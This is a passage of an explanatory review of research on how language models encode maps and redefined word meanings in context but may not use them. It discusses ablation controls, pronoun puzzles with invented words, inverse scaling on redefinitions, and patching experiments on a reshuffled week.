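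As a control, they applied a disturbance of the same size to the same number of random directions at right angles to the map. They measured how much each intervention lowered the log probability of the correct answer. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 square grid.

| Intervention | Cost without demonstrations | Cost with 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
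| Disturbing random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |
| Difference | −0.104 | +0.054 |

If the logarithms are natural, removing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 11% without demonstrations and 10% with them. The random disturbance lowered it by 20% and 5%, respectively.

Matsutani and colleagues base their conclusion on the change in the difference between the two interventions. This change, called the interaction, is

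Δ = (*G*₁₆ − *R*₁₆) − (*G*₀ − *R*₀),

where *G* is the cost of removing the map, *R* is the cost of the random disturbance, and the subscripts give the number of demonstrations. Here Δ is 0.158. It was positive for all 15 combinations of model and topology, and 12 of the 15 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The three exceptions were the square grids in Qwen3-8B.

In the example above, almost all of the positive interaction comes from the random disturbance, which did much less harm with demonstrations than without. Removing the map also did slightly less harm with demonstrations, so a positive interaction doesn't mean that demonstrations made the removal more harmful. Averages over the five topologies show how the three models differ.

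| Model | Map, no demonstrations | Map, 16 demonstrations | Random, no demonstrations | Random, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.269 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.050 |

The performance drop from the random disturbance shrank in all 15 combinations, by 0.114 on average. The drop from removing the map grew in eight and shrank in seven, with an average change close to zero. Only Qwen3-14B fits the simple account that demonstrations make the map matter more, since its drop from removing the map grew on all five topologies.

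### Is the random disturbance a fair control?

The control pushes the hidden state to an unusual value along a random direction instead of removing information. Suppose that a word's state differs from the average by 10 units along a map direction and by 1 unit along a random direction. Removing the map changes the 10 to 0. To match the size of this change, the control subtracts 10 along the random direction, which changes the 1 to −9.

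This could explain why the control did more harm than removing the map in 14 of the 15 combinations without demonstrations. Models may perform poorly with unusual hidden states when a task is unfamiliar, and better once demonstrations have made the task clear. If so, a positive interaction could arise even if the model used its map no more than before.

One argument still supports the interpretation that Matsutani and colleagues favour. The same intervention lowers the log probability of the correct word less when the model is more confident in that word. If an intervention lowers the correct word's score by one unit relative to the other words, a probability of 0.2 falls to 0.08, a drop of 0.87 in log probability, while a probability of 0.8 falls to 0.60, a drop of 0.30. As demonstrations make a model more confident, the drop from both interventions should therefore shrink. In Qwen3-4B,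 the drop from removing the map hardly shrank, which may mean that the map had become more important.

With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, removing the map did more harm than the control in nine of the 15 combinations. Without demonstrations, it did so in only one. This makes it more plausible that the map played some causal role, although the published significance tests concern the interaction, not these individual differences. When the researchers repeated the 4-by-4 experiment with Qwen3-4B in five runs, in every run removing the map did more harm than the control when the prompt included demonstrations and less when it didn't.

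The removal was also far from complete. Twenty rounds lowered the probe's score at layer 20 only from 0.78 to 0.70 without demonstrations and from 0.76 to 0.68 with 16. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much the models relied on information about neighbours. On the other hand, the removed directions may also help the model tell words apart or recall which words followed which. Matsutani and colleagues note that their comparison with an unrelated random subspace does not control for removing other representations relevant to the task.

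The results with shuffled walks limit what the intervention can show. The Qwen3 models answered almost as well when shuffling had removed the information about neighbours from the walk, so their maps can have contributed only a little to their accuracy. The closed models depended much more on the order of the walk, which is the best evidence that models use what they encode, but the researchers couldn't intervene on those models' hidden states, which would have been the most direct test of the cause.

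A stronger experiment would restore information as well as remove it. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a different task, in which models infer concepts from descriptions after a few demonstrations. It identifies a subspace in the middle-to-late layers that becomes more similar across contexts as demonstrations accumulate. Removing this subspace harmed performance, and restoring it in corrupted prompts brought performance back. The recovery is the stronger evidence, because random damage can lower performance for many reasons but rarely improves it. In AWM, an experimenter could shuffle the query's walk and then restore only the map's directions from the intact version. If accuracy recovered, that would indicate that the model uses information in the map.

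### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues report that demonstrations also improved performance on more practical tasks. They used models from the Qwen3, Gemma-4 and Ministral-3 families.

| Task | What the model must infer | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | The rule that transforms one coloured grid into another | Share of correct cells, best of two attempts |
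| Mind2Web | The next action on an unfamiliar website | Share of correct steps |
| Othello | The state of the board after 8 to 52 moves | Whether the next move is legal |

The demonstrations came from different puzzles, websites or games than the query. Exact solutions were rare on ARC-AGI, so the researchers counted correct cells instead. This weakens the result, because a model can score higher by producing a grid of the right size or copying the cells that don't change, without finding the rule.

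Elimination may help in Othello too. The prompt doesn't name the game, but the demonstrations show that no square is played twice. After 52 moves, only eight of the 64 squares are empty, so a model that learned to avoid used squares would make legal moves more often without tracking the board. The researchers did not test whether internal maps caused the gains on these tasks. They describe greater use of such representations as only one reason demonstrations help.

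## Does the gap appear when words are defined in plain language?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the model has to infer new meanings from how the prompt uses the words. People more often state a new meaning directly, as when a contract says that "the Supplier" means a particular company. The results with random walks carry over to such cases only if models also encode stated definitions without using them.

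Suppose a prompt redefines π as 462, and the model still answers that the first digit of π is 3. The model may have encoded the new value, but the old value overrode it. It may never have encoded the new value. Or it may have encoded the new value but been unable to use it for this question, which could happen even if π had no old value. The gap in AWM resembles this last failure, because the words had no positions before the grid assigned them. A study that records only answers can show that a model fell back on the old meaning, but not what its hidden states contained.

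### An invented verb in a pronoun puzzle

An invented word has no old meaning for a model to rely on. *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) tests models on such words by adding them to sentences that contain an ambiguous pronoun. In one original sentence, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the model has to work out that "they" means the councilmen. The new version replaces "feared" with "plested" and defines "to plest" as to be scared of something or to want to avoid it. Without the definition, a model can only guess whether "they" means the councilmen or the demonstrators.

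The researchers wrote out both readings of each sentence, one with "the city councilmen" in place of "they" and one with "the demonstrators", and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the rest of the text. Given five solved examples, the largest model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, was right on 95.6% of the original sentences but only 78.6% of those with invented words. On a second set of sentences, its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 68.5%. The smallest models were close to the 50% expected by chance. Ten volunteers scored 91.7% and 83.3% on the versions with invented words, so these words make the task harder for people too, but by much less.

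Eisenschlos and colleagues also moved the definition and tried familiar words with new meanings. These are PaLM's scores on the first set of sentences.

| Key word | No definition | Definition before the sentence | Definition after the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word, usual meaning | 95.6% | 85.5% | 93.8% |
| Invented word | 52.0% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| Familiar word, new meaning | 51.1% | 66.1% | 75.6% |

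The middle column is the most like an ordinary prompt, where the definition comes first. There, even a correct definition of a word that PaLM already knew lowered its score by ten points, so part of the drop comes from the format. Scores were 13 points lower still with an invented word, and another six points lower with a familiar word given a new meaning. This last difference suggests that the old meaning interferes, although it was only two points on the second set of sentences.

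The headline scores come from the last column, where the model reads "plested" before the definition, so its hidden state for "plested" can't reflect the definition. The model answers correctly when it assigns the definition a higher probability after one reading than after the other. This requires relating the definition to the sentence, but it doesn't require encoding a new meaning and then applying it.

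### When π is 462

The example of π comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entries. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 questions, each with one answer that fits the redefinition and one that fits the usual meaning. For the first digit of π, these are 4 and 3, respectively. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every question they sampled.

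In every series of models, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, while more than half of the largest, including Chinchilla and PaLM, scored at or below it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. But the small models may have scored above chance without understanding the redefinition. In the π question, a model could get the right answer by repeating the start of the number it had just read.

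The same result appeared in a formal language, Python. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested models on code that swaps the names of two built-in functions, so that "len" prints and "print" measures length. Large models still preferred to continue with the usual names, which were wrong after the swap.

These failures depended partly on the prompt. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that a single demonstration changed the trend on all the contest's tasks, so that accuracy either stayed level as models grew or fell and then recovered. Level accuracy can still be low, but where accuracy recovered, the larger models could do more of the task than their answers without a demonstration showed.

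Models still make the error in more recent tests. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) assigned new values to physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models did worse and were more often confident in wrong answers. Changing the prompting strategy or the answer format affected the results but didn't stop models from using the memorised values.

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. In one problem, writing two letters side by side, as in *AB*, means "*A* or *B*" instead of the usual "*A* and *B*". The model has to simplify *AB* + *A*′*B*, where + means "or" and *A*′ means "not *A*". Under the new definition, this becomes

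(*A* + *B*) + (*A*′ + *B*) = 1,

because either *A* or its opposite is always true. Under the usual definition, the answer is *B*. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered *B*, while Claude followed the new definition.

Claude made its own mistake on a problem that redefined a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, to output 1 only when both inputs are 1. It rejected this definition and used the standard one. This answer is unusual in showing that the model encoded the new definition, since it could not otherwise have rejected it. It is debatable whether the rejection is an error, because an engineer who read the same definition in a manual might also suspect a misprint.

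The three models scored 85.7%, 85.7% and 71.4% on redefinitions, which matches six, six and five correct answers out of seven, or four errors in 21 answers. Thota and colleagues describe redefinitions as the hardest kind of problem for all three models, but their results show equal or lower scores on other kinds. The test shows that strong models of early 2026 could still fall back on an old meaning in a one-line problem, but it is too small to show how often. The models followed most of the redefinitions.

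### A definition against the rest of the prompt

A stated definition also competes with other text in the prompt. Goworek and Dubossarsky measured this in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), testing Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words. In a typical prompt, they told the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse" and then to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray.

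Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. The researchers then inserted one more sentence between the instruction and the question.

| Sentence after "letter" comes to mean "mouse" | Use of the words | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| The letter eats crumbs | Follows the instruction | Almost none |
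| The mouse eats crumbs | Ordinary | Preference returns to "mouse" |

A later sentence that used the two words in the opposite way to the instruction also reversed the preference. The same sentences had little effect when the prompt contained no redefinition, so the model must have combined the instruction with the sentence.

A single use of a word can therefore outweigh an explicit statement about it, but this isn't clearly a failure. The instruction redefines "letter" but doesn't rule out calling a mouse a "mouse". Once another sentence has used "mouse" in the ordinary way, completing the question with "mouse" is reasonable. The probabilities also don't show whether the new meaning of "letter" had disappeared from the hidden states or was still available there for a question that required it.

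In *CoLLEGe*, Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024) argue that extra text in the prompt can distract a model from a new concept. They took fill-in-the-blank questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and replaced the difficult word with a new token. The prompt included example sentences to explain the token, with or without a definition.

| Example sentences in the prompt | Accuracy without a definition | Accuracy with a definition |
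|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 24.0% |

The definition helped most when there was only one example. Further examples may have drawn the model away from the definition, or they may have made the definition redundant. The pattern could also be chance, since the reported spread around each score was three to seven points.

Teehan and colleagues' own method uses an additional network to read the example sentences, instead of putting them in the prompt. The network computes a list of numbers to represent the new word, which the language model then uses like that of any other word. With this method, accuracy without a definition rose to between 35.0% and 44.5%, so the example sentences contained more usable information than the prompted model extracted. But the additional network was trained for this purpose, so its success does not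 show that the prompted model had encoded the information without using it.

### The week in a new order

The days of the week allow a more direct test, because researchers know what their old arrangement looks like in hidden states. Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a ring in a shuffled order and gave the model random pairs of days that were next to each other on the new ring. This is still definition by use, but the new order conflicts with a strong old one. The old ring remained in the first two directions, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

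At first, the model predicted days according to the ordinary week. It did so less and less as the pairs contradicted that order, quickly at first, and with more context it moved to the new order. Dirichlet energy fell in the third and fourth directions, where the new ring lay. The old week was the larger pattern and was still easy to decode even as the answers departed from it, which is the reverse of the gap in AWM. How much of the variation a pattern accounts for is evidently a poor guide to its influence on the output. The new ring may not have produced the answers either, since the model could have copied them from earlier pairs.

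In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) tell the model in the prompt that the calendar has been redefined, list the seven days in their new order, and state that the last day leads back to the first. If the order is Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday, Friday, then Saturday follows Monday and Wednesday follows Friday.

They looked for this order in the hidden state of the prompt's last token, just before the model answers. For each day, they averaged this state over 36 questions about that day, such as which day comes three steps later. After subtracting the average over all days, they measured the angle between each pair of days and compared it with

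*T*ᵢⱼ = min(|*i* − *j*|, *N* − |*i* − *j*|),

the number of steps between positions *i* and *j* on a ring of *N* days. Monday and Friday are at positions 1 and 6 if the count starts at 0, so they are two steps apart in the new week. In the ordinary week they are three apart. The score is a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the angles put the pairs in the same order as the steps. It resembles the distance correlation used for grids, but depends only on how the distances rank.

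| Model | Match with the new order | Match with the ordinary order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4, 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4, E2B (the smallest) | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-3.5, 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-3.5, 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-3.5, 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 |

In the large models, the stated order had completely replaced the ordinary one at this token. For Gemma-4 31B, the stated order tied for the best fit among all 5,040 possible orders of the days, and 14 of the 15 tied orders are the same ring, differing only in starting point or direction. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the ordinary order remained stronger. Llama-3.1-8B barely formed the stated order, with a score of 0.08.

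This result may differ from the earlier weekday test because the researchers read hidden states at different points in the text. David and Fomin found that the hidden state at the day's own name still reflected the ordinary week, and that the new order became dominant only towards the end of the sentence. Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the day names. The two studies also used different models and different forms of definition, so they don't show that statements reshape hidden states more strongly than examples do. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same shuffled week in both forms and reading the same token each time.

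A statement in the prompt can also determine what kind of arrangement the hidden states form. When the prompt described the seven days as a family tree instead of a ring, the hidden states grouped them by their level in the tree. The experiment most similar to the grids in AWM used nine unrelated nouns, with a prompt that described which nouns were to the right of or below others. In Gemma-4 31B, distances between hidden states had a correlation of 0.43 with distances on the grid, which was clearly weaker than for the rings.

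The ring, like the grid, could be a by-product of mixing, because a numbered list puts each day next to its new neighbours. David and Fomin tested part of this by naming the first and last days together without stating that one leads to the other, and the gap between them stayed open. When the prompt stated the connection through position numbers, without putting the two names side by side, the gap partly closed in Gemma-4 31B but hardly at all in Qwen-3.5 27B. Closeness in the text therefore can't explain all of Gemma's result, but it remains a plausible explanation for much of the ring.

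### Swapping one day for another

To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin patched its hidden states. In a question about Monday, they replaced the hidden state at "Monday" with the one for "Friday" from the same context. This swap should change the answer from Saturday to Wednesday in the example week, and from Tuesday to Saturday in a prompt with the ordinary calendar.

Gemma-4 31B gave the expected answer every time in both calendars, across 42 ordered pairs of days and two shuffled orders. A random vector of the same size produced that answer 14% of the time, which is chance. David and Fomin conclude that the model computes the answer from a map it builds on demand, because a fixed table stored in its weights would give the same answer in both calendars.

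This rules out a lookup table in the weights, but not a search of the prompt. An induction circuit could take "Friday" from the patched state, find it in the list and copy the next day, without using a ring. The patch shows that the answer depends on which day is represented and that the model follows the stated order. David and Fomin acknowledge that the patch does not show which direction in the hidden states carries the effect.

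Their results for a smaller model make the ring look less necessary. Qwen-3.5 9B had almost no new ring for the days, yet after a patch at its most responsive layer, it named the correct day under the new order 89% of the time. The two measurements did not use exactly the same questions and orders, but a model that names the right successor without a clear ring is probably getting it from the list. Across the eight models, those with a clearer ring tended to have better one-step accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.83), but both also improve with size.

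### One step works, several steps fail

Copying helps less with questions that take several steps, such as which day comes two steps after Monday (Thursday in the example week). The large models answered one-step questions perfectly, but their accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. The table gives the average over one to six steps.

| How the model answers | Gemma-4 31B | Qwen-3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
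| At once, with only the name | 57% | 44% |
| Step by step, as the prompt dictates | 100% | 99% |
| With its own free reasoning | 100% | 89% |

If the one-step answers were all correct here too, the models were right on about 48% and 33% of the longer questions when they answered immediately, both above the 14% expected by chance. The same models stayed close to perfect on the ordinary week at every number of steps, so they could count several days ahead without writing anything down. In free reasoning, by contrast, all nine of Qwen's errors were replies that ran out of space while the model was working out whether to start counting from 0 or 1.

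This is the clearest case of the gap with a plain-language definition. In Gemma-4 31B, the researchers measured the ring separately for each number of steps, and its match with the new order stayed between 0.71 and 0.88, so the order was still readable on questions where many answers were wrong. A model could encode the new week and use it for one step but fail to use it for three, much as the reasoning models in AWM could name neighbours on a grid but not apply a rule to the grid.

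The evidence does not show that the ring was inert. The scores average over right and wrong answers, so the ring may have been weaker on the questions that the model got wrong. In a second patch, the models also made some use of the order beyond one step. Replacing the number of steps in the question changed the answer to match in every case for Gemma-4 31B and in 96% for Qwen-3.5 27B. But this test included only questions that the model could answer correctly, so it provides no evidence about the failures.

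The depth account would also predict this failure if each further step has to wait for the result of the previous one.

The studies differ in which failure they could have detected.

| Study | Old meaning wins | New meaning not encoded | New meaning encoded but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenschlos and colleagues, invented words | Excluded by design | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| McKenzie and colleagues, Redefine | Detectable from the answer | Not detectable | Not detectable |
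| Thota and colleagues | Detectable from the answer | Not detectable | Only if the reply mentions the definition |
| Goworek and Dubossarsky | Detectable from the probabilities | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Teehan and colleagues | Excluded by design | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Park and colleagues, weekdays | Detectable | Detectable | Suggestive only, without deleting the new ring |
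| David and Fomin | Detectable | Detectable | Suggestive only, because the patch changes the day and not the ring |

### Reading stated facts from hidden states

Probes can recover other information from a plain description besides the order of days. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used texts that first describe the contents of several beakers and then report changes to them. A probe predicted each beaker's final contents from the hidden states of the words that first described that beaker.

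The same method could separate the three failures for a stated definition. An experimenter could redefine a familiar word, train a probe on prompts where the model follows the new meaning, and apply it to prompts where the model answers wrongly. If the probe found only the old meaning, the model would probably have failed to encode the new one in the form the probe was trained to detect. If the probe found the new meaning, the experimenter could delete the old meaning from the hidden states. If the answer then became correct, that would suggest that the old meaning had been overriding the new one. If the answer stayed wrong, the remaining possibility would be that the model had encoded the new meaning but could not use it for that question.
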